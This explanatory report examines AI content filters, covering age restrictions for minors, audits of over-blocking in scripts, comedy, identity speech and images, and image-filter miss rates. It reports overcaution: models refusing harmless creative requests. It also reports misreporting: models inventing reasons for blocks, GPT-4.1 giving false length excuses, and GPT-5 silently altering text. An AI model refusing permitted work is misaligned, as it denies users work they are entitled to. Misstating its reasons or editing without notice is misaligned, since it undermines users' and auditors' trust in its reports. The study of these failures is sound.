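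In October 2026, a coalition of states cited 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had declared themselves under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). This count does not show that the chat ban failed, because some accounts may be inactive and minors may keep others for different features. It also leaves out children who claimed to be adults. The company filed for bankruptcy after lawsuits from families who said their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform (CBS News, 2026, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). If the sale goes through, the buyer will have to decide whether to keep the ban.

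### ChatGPT's missing adult setting

ChatGPT has no adult setting for fiction. Sam Altman announced one in October 2025, saying OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to release it that December, delayed it to early 2026, and in March postponed it indefinitely. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the setting still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content. ChatGPT is therefore stricter than OpenAI's published rules.

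OpenAI has given two reasons for delaying ChatGPT's adult mode. It said it had more important work to do, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. It also said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relies on Financial Times reporting.

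The Next Web also describes problems that OpenAI did not emphasise. OpenAI's engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content and found it difficult to allow only some of it. When they included sexual material in the training data, the models also generated scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Latitude had the same difficulty in 2021, when it tried to permit sex between adults while blocking one forbidden kind of sexual content.

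The adult setting would have depended on OpenAI's estimate of each user's age, which was reportedly wrong about 10 percent of the time. If 1,000 people asked for erotic fiction, 100 of them under 18, and the system misjudged 10 percent of each group, it would admit 10 minors and turn away 90 adults. The reported figure does not show whether most errors were minors judged to be adults or adults judged to be minors, so the actual split could be very different.

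### Testing ChatGPT with teenagers' accounts

OpenAI restricts minors by placing users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Adults misclassified as minors can leave by verifying their age through an outside service.

OpenAI's instructions to the model forbid first-person sexual or violent roleplay on teenagers' accounts, even if it is not graphic. This suggests that the similar ban in the company's usage policies also refers to the user's age, not the character's. If so, only an adult could play a young drummer boy in a Civil War battle.

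*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested these protections. The institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August 2026 launch and half after. Most of the accounts belonged to fictional users aged 13 to 17. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for minors. Much of its case concerned mental health crises and alerts to parents, and the results on fiction were better.

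ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It was less consistent when the romance was implied. It rejected lines such as "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the tester's partner.

It also wrote some violent scenes that the rules forbid. In one, it declined to play a woman threatening herself with a gun, then immediately continued the scene from the point of view of someone facing her. In another, it played a father protecting his daughter during a shooting at a carnival. He took her hand, looked for cover and waited for instructions from the emergency services.

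The carnival scene breaks OpenAI's rule, so the institute was right to count it as a failure, but that doesn't show the scene would harm a seventeen-year-old. Novels for teenagers contain far worse, and a filter that enforced the rule perfectly would block many ordinary adventure stories. A high failure rate on a strict rule can therefore be less serious than a low failure rate on a lenient one.

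The institute's most worrying result for the age limits was that the system that sets the restrictions did not switch any of the test accounts registered to nineteen-year-olds to the teenage version, even though ChatGPT's replies referred to the user as 13. Over seven days, testers had used these accounts to send about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, writing about middle school, puberty and summer camps.

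The number of prompts makes this result look more certain than it is. OpenAI restricts whole accounts rather than single messages, so the sample size is the number of accounts tested, which the institute gives only as "several". If it tested five and none switched, the true switching rate for such accounts could still be as high as about 45 percent, with 95 percent confidence. OpenAI's system also considers an account's age and patterns of use, so it may do better after months than after a week. But a child who lies about their age would be unprotected in the meantime.

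OpenAI disputed the report, saying that much of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That might explain some of the missing alerts to parents, but it doesn't explain the roleplay or the adult accounts, which had no parental controls. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though its verdict in this case was unfavorable.

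The institute compared two periods, so it could not separate the effect of the teenage settings from other changes to the model. It also did not measure how often its raters agreed. The refusals of sexual roleplay are the most reliable result, because they were the same in both periods and are easy to recognise.

### Did users leave for unfiltered platforms?

Some AI Dungeon players wanted to leave in 2021. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's Discord chat server grew from zero to more than 6,000 members within days of Latitude's announcement, before NovelAI had released a test version. Players claimed on social media to have cancelled their AI Dungeon subscriptions, and the game's rating in Google's app store fell to 2.6 out of 5, after once being as high as 4.8.

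These figures are better evidence that players were angry than that they left. Joining a Discord server is free, and a player could join NovelAI's out of curiosity and still use AI Dungeon. Some players tried to lower the app's rating, so the rating does not reflect the average customer's opinion. The size of the movement also depends on the comparison. Six thousand people would be about 30 percent of the 20,000 daily players that OpenAI's website then attributed to the game, but 0.6 percent of the million people who had tried it within six weeks of its launch.

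Players also had privacy reasons to leave. Within a few weeks, they learned that a security flaw had exposed their stories and that employees might read them. A better filter without human review might have driven away far fewer people. To separate these causes, researchers would need payment records from both companies or a survey that followed the same players for several months.

The later restrictions are even harder to assess. The Next Web notes that smaller, less scrutinised companies already sell AI-generated adult material, but this does not show that ChatGPT's users went to them when OpenAI postponed its adult setting. It is also impossible to tell from Character.AI's remaining accounts how many teenagers moved to another chatbot after November 2025. The new company's records would list any teenager who claimed to be an adult as an adult.

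## How much harmless writing and art do filters block?

Commercial filters let nearly all everyday requests through, but they stop a much larger share of harmless requests that touch on violence, nudity, illness or identity. In tests published in 2025, three companies' text filters blocked 0.15 to 4 percent of ordinary picture captions. In a 2024 audit that asked image generators for people and subjects that are often stigmatized, about 24 percent of the attempts triggered some form of moderation.

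Complaints about filters tend to combine over-blocking with disagreement about the rules themselves, such as Midjourney's ban on nudity. Most studies count both because outsiders can see that a request failed but have to guess which rule, if any, it broke.

### Television scripts

During the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues set out to test whether ChatGPT could write good television. It often refused to write anything, so they studied the refusals instead, in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (2024). They started from a list of the 100 most-watched shows in the United States and collected up to three summaries of every first-season episode, 3,309 in all. The summaries ranged from one sentence to a scene-by-scene account. The researchers replaced most of the names with letters so that the models would have to invent a script instead of recalling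 the show.

The researchers generated two scripts from each summary with GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and one with GPT-4. They ran them through OpenAI's moderation service, along with 81 real scripts from the same shows.

| Scripts | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |
| Real | 81 | 69.1% |

The service flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, a rating that warns only that a show may be unsuitable for younger children, and 71 percent of those rated TV-14. The sample was small, with 81 scripts in total, but these shares are still high for a company that admits users from the age of 13.

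Most flags were for violence. The five shows with the largest share of flagged GPT-3.5 scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, four of which are about superheroes. Genre mattered more than age rating. In the researchers' statistical model, the crime label raised the chance of a flag by about 17 percentage points, while a higher age rating raised it by about 4.

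Users could still read some flagged text. In late 2023, ChatGPT wrote out its whole answer and then left it alone, highlighted it in orange with a warning that it might violate the content policy, or hid it and showed a red notice. It also answered prompts that it had flagged. The moderation service gives only a yes or no and a score for each category, so the audit can't show how many flagged scripts ChatGPT would have highlighted and how many it would have hidden.

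In Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024), Sorelle Friedler, one of the senior researchers, says that 69 percent of the real scripts "wouldn't make it through the content filters". This overstates the data, because a screenwriter who pasted in her own crime script and asked for notes might well have received them, along with an orange warning box.

The classifier may have been right, because OpenAI defined its violence category as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". By that definition, a murder mystery should score high, like the war film in OpenAI's documentation.

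### Does length explain the gap?

The real scripts were about twenty times as long as the generated ones, so they had more room for violent scenes such as stabbings. In a pilot test, the best prompt Mahomed and colleagues found produced scripts averaging 576 words, while real scripts averaged 11,728.

If every 576-word stretch of a real script had the same 18.6 percent chance of a flag as a GPT-3.5 script, and the stretches were independent, a script with twenty stretches would have a more than 98 percent chance (1 − 0.814²⁰) of containing at least one flagged stretch. By this rough calculation, length alone could more than account for the gap. But the stretches are not independent, since violence clusters in violent shows. The service also scored each script as a whole, so one gunshot may count for less in a long script that is mostly talk.

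The audit did not control for length. Because scores varied slightly from run to run, it also scored each script repeatedly, 60 times for real scripts and 20 times for generated ones. If one flag in any run was enough to count a script as flagged, borderline real scripts had three times as many chances. Researchers could resolve most of this uncertainty by cutting the real scripts into 576-word passages and scoring those. Until then, the 69 percent figure fairly describes how the service treated full-length scripts, but it is weak evidence that humans write more violently than GPT-4.

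The models do seem to have written tamer television scripts than people do. Real scripts scored considerably higher for sexual content. When GPT-4 worked from a long summary, the service flagged the summary more often than the resulting script, which suggests that GPT-4 left things out. But length could again explain the omissions, because a scene-by-scene plot doesn't fit into 576 words.

GPT-4 also sometimes seemed to refuse a request but wrote the script anyway. The researchers searched its responses for phrases about copyright or being unable to fulfil a request. They found 43 responses with such phrases, 34 of which still included a script. For the first episode of *Sex Education*, GPT-4 produced an apology that the material might be explicit, followed by the whole script under the title "Undercover High".

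### Writing about identity

Several of the same researchers then asked whether filters wrongly flag writing about some groups of people more than others. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Anigboro, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested five moderation services on more than 570,000 texts. Most of the texts were online comments, and the rest included summaries of films and television episodes. Earlier researchers had labelled the comments as acceptable or not, and the team relied on age ratings for the summaries.

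Three of the services return a verdict, with or without a score. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 19 percent of the acceptable texts, Meta's Llama Guard 20 percent, and a version of Anthropic's Claude with moderation instructions 30 percent. These rates are high partly because the collection contains many arguments about race, religion and sex, and people disagree about what is acceptable on those subjects. The labels also follow other organisations' rules, so some of the flags counted as wrong may be correct under the service's own rules.

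For each group, the researchers divided the false positive rate on texts about that group by the rate on all texts:

suppression = false positive rate for the group ÷ overall false positive rate

If a service wrongly flags 10 percent of all acceptable texts and 20 percent of those about Muslims, the ratio is 2. The services tended to wrongly flag writing about seven of the nine groups more often than other writing. The exceptions were Christians and straight people. Almost all the services wrongly flagged writing about religions other than Christianity disproportionately often.

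Writing about white people also fared worse than average, and OpenAI's highest ratio, 6.44, was for writing about men, so the results don't show a simple bias against minorities. The figure for men is doubtful, though. A program sorted many of the texts into groups by looking for certain words, and its list for men included common swear words such as "prick", so the figure may reflect how the service treats swearing. When Anigboro and colleagues checked the program against human labels, it was right about men only 77 percent of the time, compared with at least 92 percent for every other group.

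### Comedians

Comedy is a hard test for filters because so much of it is deliberately offensive. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues ran workshops with 20 professional comedians in 2023, half of them at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and then discussed the results.

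Several comedians complained that the models would not write sexual, dark or offensive jokes. One, whose act has dark moments, said the model seemed to treat the request as a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped producing anything. Another asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about "fostering a respectful and inclusive environment". A third then pointed out that the model had readily written a monologue from the perspective of a white man.

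The comparison consists of only one request on each side, and the two were worded differently, so the refusals might have come from the subject, the wording or chance. A fair test would use the same sentence, change only the identity and repeat each version perhaps a hundred times. Bias is still a reasonable suspicion because the result fits the pattern in the larger audit.

The comedians' best argument was that writers often start with crude or cruel material and improve it, so a filter that rejects the first draft interrupts them before they have decided what to keep. "A writer is going to moderate themselves," one said. This is persuasive for someone preparing a stage act, who will have to face the audience, but less so for an anonymous user who wants a page of jokes about a classmate.

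The comedians had other complaints besides the filters. Many found the jokes bland, and some blamed the models' lack of personal experience. Mirowski and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind, had expected complaints about censorship and asked about it directly, which probably produced more of them. But they recruited only comedians who already used AI, who were likely more forgiving than most.

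### Pictures of bodies, illness and work

Riccio and colleagues looked for cases where image generators blocked prompts more because of stigma than danger. They wrote 161 prompts, mostly for realistic portraits, on subjects such as health, income, work, politics and artistic nudity. In 2024, they gave each prompt to five models: three Stability AI models, Midjourney, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which they used through a Microsoft website. Of the 805 attempts, 24.17 percent were moderated in some way.

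All five models rejected every prompt that contained the word "nude" or a variation of it, including prompts for a new version of a Modigliani painting and a scene of visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. Midjourney and the Stability AI models did produce some nudes when a prompt referred to a famous painting without using the word. Their image checks evidently let these nudes through, so the rejections probably came from a list of banned words. OpenAI's and Midjourney's guidelines banned all nudity at the time, so the Modigliani prompt broke their rules anyway. The museum scene is a better example of over-blocking, at least at Stability AI, whose rules banned only explicit material.

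Some of the other results are harder to defend:

- Four of the five models blocked a breastfeeding baby.
- Four blocked a pole dancer, though none blocked a mafia boss.
- At least two classified pictures of a person with severe acne as unsafe.
- Four refused to draw a person with anorexia.

Riccio and colleagues see a sign of gender bias in the models drawing a mafia boss but not a pole dancer, because the dancer's job is usually legal and the boss's is not. A simpler explanation is that a picture of a pole dancer may well include nudity, which the rules restrict, whereas a portrait of a mafia boss is a man in a suit. It was right to allow the mafia boss, but since most pole dancers wear some clothing, the models could also have drawn the dancer and checked the result. Bias may still have influenced how the companies built their lists, but we can't tell from this pair of prompts.

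The overall figure depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Artistic subjects, including nudity, made up 43 of the 161 prompts, and a set with fewer of them would have produced a lower figure. The researchers describe the prompts as illustrative cases and acknowledge that they did not repeat them. The lack of repetition matters most for the stranger results. DALL-E 3 returned a black screen for an environmentalist president and fewer pictures than usual for several other politicians, but did not block a communist dictator. A second attempt might have reversed all of these results.

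### Why ordinary captions nearly always pass

Tests by Qi and colleagues give a very different impression. They tested their own system and existing text filters on about 11,000 harmless captions from two collections that researchers commonly use to train and test image models. The table shows the share of captions that each filter let through.

| Text filter | Conceptual Captions (about 9,000) | COCO (about 2,000) |
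|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 99.00% | 99.00% |
| Microsoft Azure | 98.00% | 99.85% |
| Amazon Web Services | 96.00% | 98.75% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 70.60% | 64.87% |
| GuardT2I | 27.17% | 52.34% |

The first three are commercial services, and the other two are freely available filters. GuardT2I would be useless for most products because it blocked nearly three quarters of the captions in the larger collection. A small company that chose a free filter because it caught a lot of forbidden material could lose its customers.

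The commercial results are compatible with the image audit because the two studies asked for different things. Captions in these collections mostly describe scenes such as a woman walking along a pavement, and very few mention bodies or disease. If s is the share of a user's harmless requests that concern sensitive subjects, h is the share of those that the filter blocks, and e is the share of ordinary requests that it blocks, then:

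share of harmless requests blocked = s × h + (1 − s) × e

Suppose a filter blocks 24 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and 1 percent of ordinary ones. If 2 percent of a birthday card maker's requests are on sensitive subjects, the filter would block about 1.5 percent of all their requests. If half of a medical illustrator's requests are on sensitive subjects, it would block 12.5 percent. The illustrator could accurately call the filter a constant nuisance even though the card maker, just as accurately, calls it barely noticeable.

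A single company's results also depend heavily on the type of text. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 19 percent of acceptable texts in the identity audit but only 1 percent of these captions.

Each caption test measured only one text filter, while a real service may also refuse the request or block the finished picture. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which examines pictures, blocked another 2.3 percent of the results for the larger collection and 0.6 percent for the smaller. Small rates add up over a project. A picture-book author who sends 50 ordinary prompts through a filter with a 1 percent false positive rate has about a 39 percent chance of at least one wrongful block. At a 4 percent rate, the chance is 87 percent.

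### What users said on Reddit

After reading the companies' policies, Gao and colleagues searched Reddit communities devoted to six tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot's image generator, Gemini, Midjourney and Perplexity) for users' posts about moderation in creative work. They found 1,123 relevant posts and analysed a random sample of 130, with 3,839 comments.

| Complaint | Tools it concerned, out of six |
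|---|---|
| The filter ignored the creative context | 6 |
| It blocked harmless requests | 5 |
| It treated similar requests differently | 5 |
| The tool did not explain the block clearly | 5 |
| The rules were unclear | 3 |
| Appeals were slow or useless | 3 |

One user found that the word "headshot" could block a request for a portrait. Another could not get a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married, but could get one of Nightwing and Starfire, two other superheroes from the same publisher. Writers of horror, fantasy and romance complained that the tools were stricter than network television or books for young teenagers.

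The lack of explanations made the problem worse. Users often received a single sentence about a policy violation, and if they asked a chatbot for the reason, it might invent one. When one of four pencil sketches of foxes disappeared, ChatGPT admitted that it did not know why. Gemini refused to write a script for a relaxation video with hypnosis and finger snapping, saying that it could be dangerous and needed a professional.

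One user waited five months to recover an OpenAI account after image prompts led to a ban. Another received so many warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and eventually stopped using the image generator. A count of blocked requests would not include the images this user never requested.

Users of three of the tools, however, praised the filters for stopping malicious requests. The researchers found examples of successful blocks for all six tools, including blocked attempts to make pornography, scams and hate speech. One person was glad that such generators had not existed when they were a teenager and that OpenAI was protecting people from them now.

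These posts can't show how often filters fail, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "censor", "ban" and "block", which angry people use more than contented ones. The sample also included very little about Perplexity, and the number of tools in the table shows only how widespread a complaint was. But the posts are good evidence of how wrongful blocks affect people, which audits seldom measure, and the praise is stronger evidence because the search favored complaints. The posts also suggest that problems with false positives like AI Dungeon's in 2021 are not limited to one small company that rushed.

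### Has over-blocking fallen since then?

The television audit was out of date within weeks, because OpenAI replaced the version of the moderation service that Mahomed and colleagues had tested. Their first trials of the new version showed major changes, but they could not compare the two properly because the old one no longer seemed to be available.

Two of the same researchers later helped build a system that repeats its tests automatically. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as policing, religion and abortion. The system sent the articles to OpenAI's moderation service every week and prompted language models to repeat each article about every two weeks.

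From July to September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the articles, and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2 percent. The moderation service flagged 2.4 percent. The drop between the two models may have little to do with filtering, because GPT-4.1 gave the article's length as a reason in about 70 percent of its refusals, while GPT-5 did so in only about 5 percent. Without those refusals, the rates would be about 1.2 and 1.1 percent, if these shares hold for the whole period.

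The stated reasons may not be the real ones, though. GPT-4.1's stated reason for not repeating an article about the persecution of Uyghurs was its length, yet it repeated more than 380 longer articles. GPT-5 sometimes left out or replaced parts of an article with no notice, and the researchers did not count these cases as refusals. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be a shift from open refusals to unannounced edits, which are harder for users to notice and for auditors to count.

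Violence still accounted for most of the moderation service's flags (81.5 percent), including some for descriptions of police dramas and films. The service also flagged a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The overall rate was low, but the kind of mistake that affected television scripts in 2023 continued to occur.

Repeating the tests also revealed changes that the companies had not announced. Over two weeks in August 2025, the share of articles on Israel's image in the world that GPT-4.1 refused rose from 20 to 60 percent. With about ten articles on each topic, that could mean only four more refusals, so it is weak evidence. After a similar rise for abortion, the researchers repeated some requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time. It refused "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused before, 75 times, so a single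 test would have had a one in four chance of missing the problem. This gives some support to the Reddit users who complained of inconsistency, and it is a good reason to distrust any single result in the image audit.

None of this measures fiction directly. Repeating an encyclopedia article is a much easier test than writing a fight scene, and Dai and colleagues chose Wikipedia because its neutral tone was unlikely to trigger a filter. OpenAI loosened its image rules in March 2025, which should have reduced the number of blocked pictures, but a rule change is only indirect evidence about the filters. The most useful next step would be running the same television summaries and real scripts through the current models and moderation service. This would be fairly easy because Mahomed and colleagues published their data and software.

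### Why companies accept some over-blocking

The main argument for tolerating wrongful blocks is that the two kinds of mistake do unequal harm. Suppose a request has a probability p of being forbidden. Letting a forbidden request through does harm M, and blocking a harmless one does harm B. Blocking does less harm on average when:

p × M > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B ÷ (B + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, the company should block anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being forbidden. The threshold rises to 50 percent if the two are equally bad.

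OpenAI's thresholds in 2023 were roughly consistent with this. From nearly 270,000 results, Mahomed and colleagues worked out that the moderation service flagged sexual content involving minors at a score of about 0.24, other sexual content at about 0.53 and violence at about 0.62. The scores are not exact probabilities, so they should not be used directly in the formula, but the service clearly required less certainty to flag the most serious category.

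Filters also have a practical justification, because developers can rarely remove all the offensive material from a model's training data. Friedler told Penn Engineering that without some moderation, the models "will spew violent and racist language at you". So even the researchers who object most to over-blocking want filters.

Very strict filters are justified for CSAM because letting it through does far more harm than blocking something harmless, but that reasoning hardly applies to a sword fight. Yet violence was the most common reason for a flag in both the television audit and the 2025 tests. Incentives probably explain part of this, since a company has to answer publicly for appalling output, while blocking a harmless story mostly hurts the writer. Danaë Metaxa, the other senior researcher on the television audit, argues that handling a subject like self-harm with enough nuance would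 take an enormous effort, and that it is not in a company's interest to make that effort.

### Warnings, context and adjustable filters

Gao and colleagues recommend that when it is unclear whether a request should be allowed, a tool should show a warning, mask the result or offer an altered version instead of blocking it. This would work well for gore and mild nudity, because readers can decide whether to uncover a battlefield scene and need only one click if the tool hid it by mistake. It wouldn't stop someone who wants a sexual picture of a colleague, because that person would click too. For CSAM it would be indefensible, since the company would already have made the illegal picture.

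Warnings also have to be harmless to the person who receives them. The Reddit user who gave up on the image generator had feared triggering more warnings, and others worried about a hidden count that might lead to a ban. A company could prevent much of this fear by stating that a warning on a borderline result will not affect the user's account.

Filters that consider context would address the most widespread complaint, and the newer ones that read a written policy should be better at it. In the identity audit, however, Claude and Llama Guard worked from written categories and still wrongly flagged at least as many acceptable texts as OpenAI's conventional classifier did. Those were 2024 models with short instructions, so current ones may do much better. Users can also give false context, for example by asking for a page of racist abuse and claiming it is dialogue for a novel. A long draft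 is more convincing evidence than a claim in the prompt, so tools that can see the whole manuscript have an advantage.

Several of the comedians wanted to set the filters themselves. Google's image search already lets users turn off its filter for explicit results, and it returned thousands of results for every prompt in the image audit. Riccio and colleagues accept that a generator has reason to be stricter, because it creates new pictures instead of finding existing ones, but they question how companies decide what is unsuitable. Gao and colleagues suggest adding parental controls and limiting adjustable filters to users with a clean record. But if the filter often makes mistakes, the horror writers who most need a looser setting will also have the worst records.

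The easiest improvement would be to tell users whether a check stopped the prompt or the finished picture, and under which rule. Someone making a picture book could then try again if the generator had added something unsuitable by chance, or rephrase the request if the prompt was the problem. This information has to come from the filter's records, because a chatbot's explanation may be made up.

Gao and colleagues also want companies to publish their complete lists of banned words. That would spare users a lot of guessing, but it would also help people get around the filters. Telling users which word in their own prompt caused the block would provide most of the benefit and reveal much less. A company might reasonably withhold even that for the most serious categories.

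## How much forbidden material do image generators still produce?

In OpenAI's 2026 tests, roughly 1 in 100 prompts designed to produce a forbidden picture succeeded despite the filters on ChatGPT's image generator. Researchers who turned off the filters on downloadable models got forbidden pictures far more often, in one case 61 percent of the time. Both groups chose prompts likely to produce forbidden pictures, so neither result shows how often ordinary customers get them.

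### How much each filter catches

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's April 2026 safety report on ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to break its rules in every category it tracks, including sex and violence, and generated 3,112 pictures. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus determined whether the picture counted as forbidden. OpenAI then worked out how many of the forbidden pictures its prompt check and its image check would have stopped. It repeated the test in thinking mode, where ChatGPT reasons about the request and can use tools before drawing.

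| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged forbidden | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Forbidden pictures caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Forbidden pictures caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Forbidden pictures caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the prompt check added 8.8 percentage points to what the image check caught alone. This figure understates the prompt check's usefulness because it includes only pictures that the image check missed. If OpenAI had counted the prompt check first, that check would have accounted for 77.2 percent, and the image check would have added nearly 19 points.

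The two checks mostly fail on different pictures. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 20 of the 685 forbidden pictures in standard mode, and both actually missed 27. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58.

The filters caught a smaller share of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode, yet no larger share of all the pictures got through. The share that gets through depends on two things:

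share of all pictures that are forbidden and missed = share that are forbidden × share of those that the filters miss

In standard mode, the model made a forbidden picture 22.0 percent of the time and the filters missed 3.9 percent of those, so about 0.86 percent got through. In thinking mode, the figures were 6.7 percent and 12.5 percent, so about 0.84 percent got through. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a permitted picture, which left the filters fewer bad pictures to catch. The remaining ones were probably subtler, which would explain why the filters missed a larger share of them. Comparing only the filters' recall would make thinking mode look more dangerous, even though slightly fewer forbidden pictures got through.

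The grader's mistakes could matter a great deal because so few pictures got through. If 1 percent of the 2,427 pictures it passed in standard mode were in fact forbidden, that would be 24 more forbidden pictures. If OpenAI's filters missed them too, the number getting through would rise from 27 to 51. Taking ten judgements from one grader reduces random errors, but it doesn't help with a kind of picture that the grader always misjudges.

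### Which subjects get through

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for Sunburst and Flare, the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5. It again used an automated evaluation and prompts designed to break its rules. Forbidden pictures got past the filters for 1.09 percent of the prompts with Sunburst and 1.41 percent with Flare.

The table shows Sunburst's results by subject. The last column is a calculation from OpenAI's figures: blocked ÷ (blocked + forbidden picture shown).

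| Subject of the prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Estimated share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Politics | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
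| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

The estimates in the last column are somewhat generous because they assume that every blocked prompt would have produced a forbidden picture, when some would have produced a harmless one.

The service blocked nearly all sexual prompts, but for every other subject it usually drew something harmless. A picture of a battle can leave out the blood, but a request for pornography leaves little to draw without the sex. Nudity is also easy to see in a finished picture, which probably helps the filter.

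Results were weakest for wrongdoing. The generator usually avoided drawing forbidden pictures, but the filters missed about a fifth of those it did draw. This may be because wrongdoing often depends on purpose, which a picture doesn't show. Two people working with chemicals could be making drugs or taking part in a school lesson.

The table does not show how well the filters stop sexual pictures of real people, the kind that led xAI to restrict Grok in January 2026. OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in the "other" group, along with religious figures, religious satire and several other subjects.

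OpenAI also doesn't give the number of prompts for each subject, but the percentages suggest that some sets were small. Images 2.0, which OpenAI tested again for comparison, showed a forbidden picture for 2.56 percent of the extremism prompts. The smallest set that fits this figure has 39 prompts, one of which led to a forbidden picture. If the set was that small, Sunburst's perfect score would mean only that it showed one fewer forbidden picture than Images 2.0, and its true failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 7 percent. Likewise, the smallest set of sexual prompts that fits the results has 193, and the drop from 2.07 percent with Images 2.0 to 0.52 percent with Sunburst would be a drop from four pictures to one.

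### What the figures leave out

Neither of these 2026 reports gives the share of harmless requests that the service allowed. OpenAI did measure this in 2025 for the first image generator built into GPT-4o. It hired outside testers and turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. OpenAI says it tracked both forbidden output and wrongful refusals.

Without the second measure, a service that refused every prompt would get a perfect score. The 2026 tests have a similar problem, because OpenAI counted any harmless picture as a success, whether or not it resembled anything the user might have wanted.

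Google's results for an earlier generator are harder to use. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, from 2025, describes tests for violence, hate, explicit sexualisation and "over-sexualization", which presumably means making a person look sexual when the prompt didn't ask for it. Specialised teams separate from the developers also ran tests, including some on child safety. In the developers' own tests, Imagen 4 performed "similar to or better than" Imagen 3, but that comparison doesn't show how often either model failed.

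Google has since moved on to other image models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* describes evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, for one of these models and says the results helped improve it and inform decisions. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1, with a card updated on 6 October 2026.

### Newer designs with the filters off

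Many newer generators run on language models instead of diffusion and understand prompts much better. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also makes them more likely to produce forbidden images. It compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its Turbo version, with five generators built on language models: Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U.

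The study used 1,184 prompts from earlier research, covering sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political material. Each model drew each prompt ten times, which produced 82,880 pictures in total. The researchers turned off all external filters to measure the models themselves. OpenAI's moderation service then labelled each picture as safe or unsafe.

The five models with newer designs generally produced more unsafe pictures than the two diffusion models. On one set of 30 prompts, the diffusion models produced them 20 and 28 percent of the time, while the others ranged from 30 percent for TokenFlow to 61 percent for Janus Pro.

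However, the diffusion models scored better partly because they often produced black patches, meaningless shapes or pictures of garbled text, which the moderation service usually labelled as safe. To check this, Leng and colleagues took 50 prompts from the message board 4chan and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures for 80 percent of the unsafe versions and 75.5 percent of the harmless ones. The Turbo model's rates were 66 and 66.5 percent. None of the five newer designs exceeded 5.5 percent.

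Because the harmless prompts failed about as often, a built-in safety measure is unlikely to be the cause. The models simply didn't understand the prompts. If u is the share of all pictures that are unsafe and d is the share that are damaged, and no damaged picture counts as unsafe, then:

unsafe share of the readable pictures = u ÷ (1 − d)

If half of the larger diffusion model's pictures on the set of 30 prompts had been damaged, for example, its 28 percent would become 56 percent of the readable ones, not far below Janus Pro's 61 percent. The real share of damaged pictures on that set could be quite different, because the researchers measured damage on the 4chan prompts, which they had chosen for their complicated language.

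The choice of judge also affects the results. OpenAI's moderation service does not check pictures for hate, so the scores are more reliable for sexual and violent pictures than for hateful ones.

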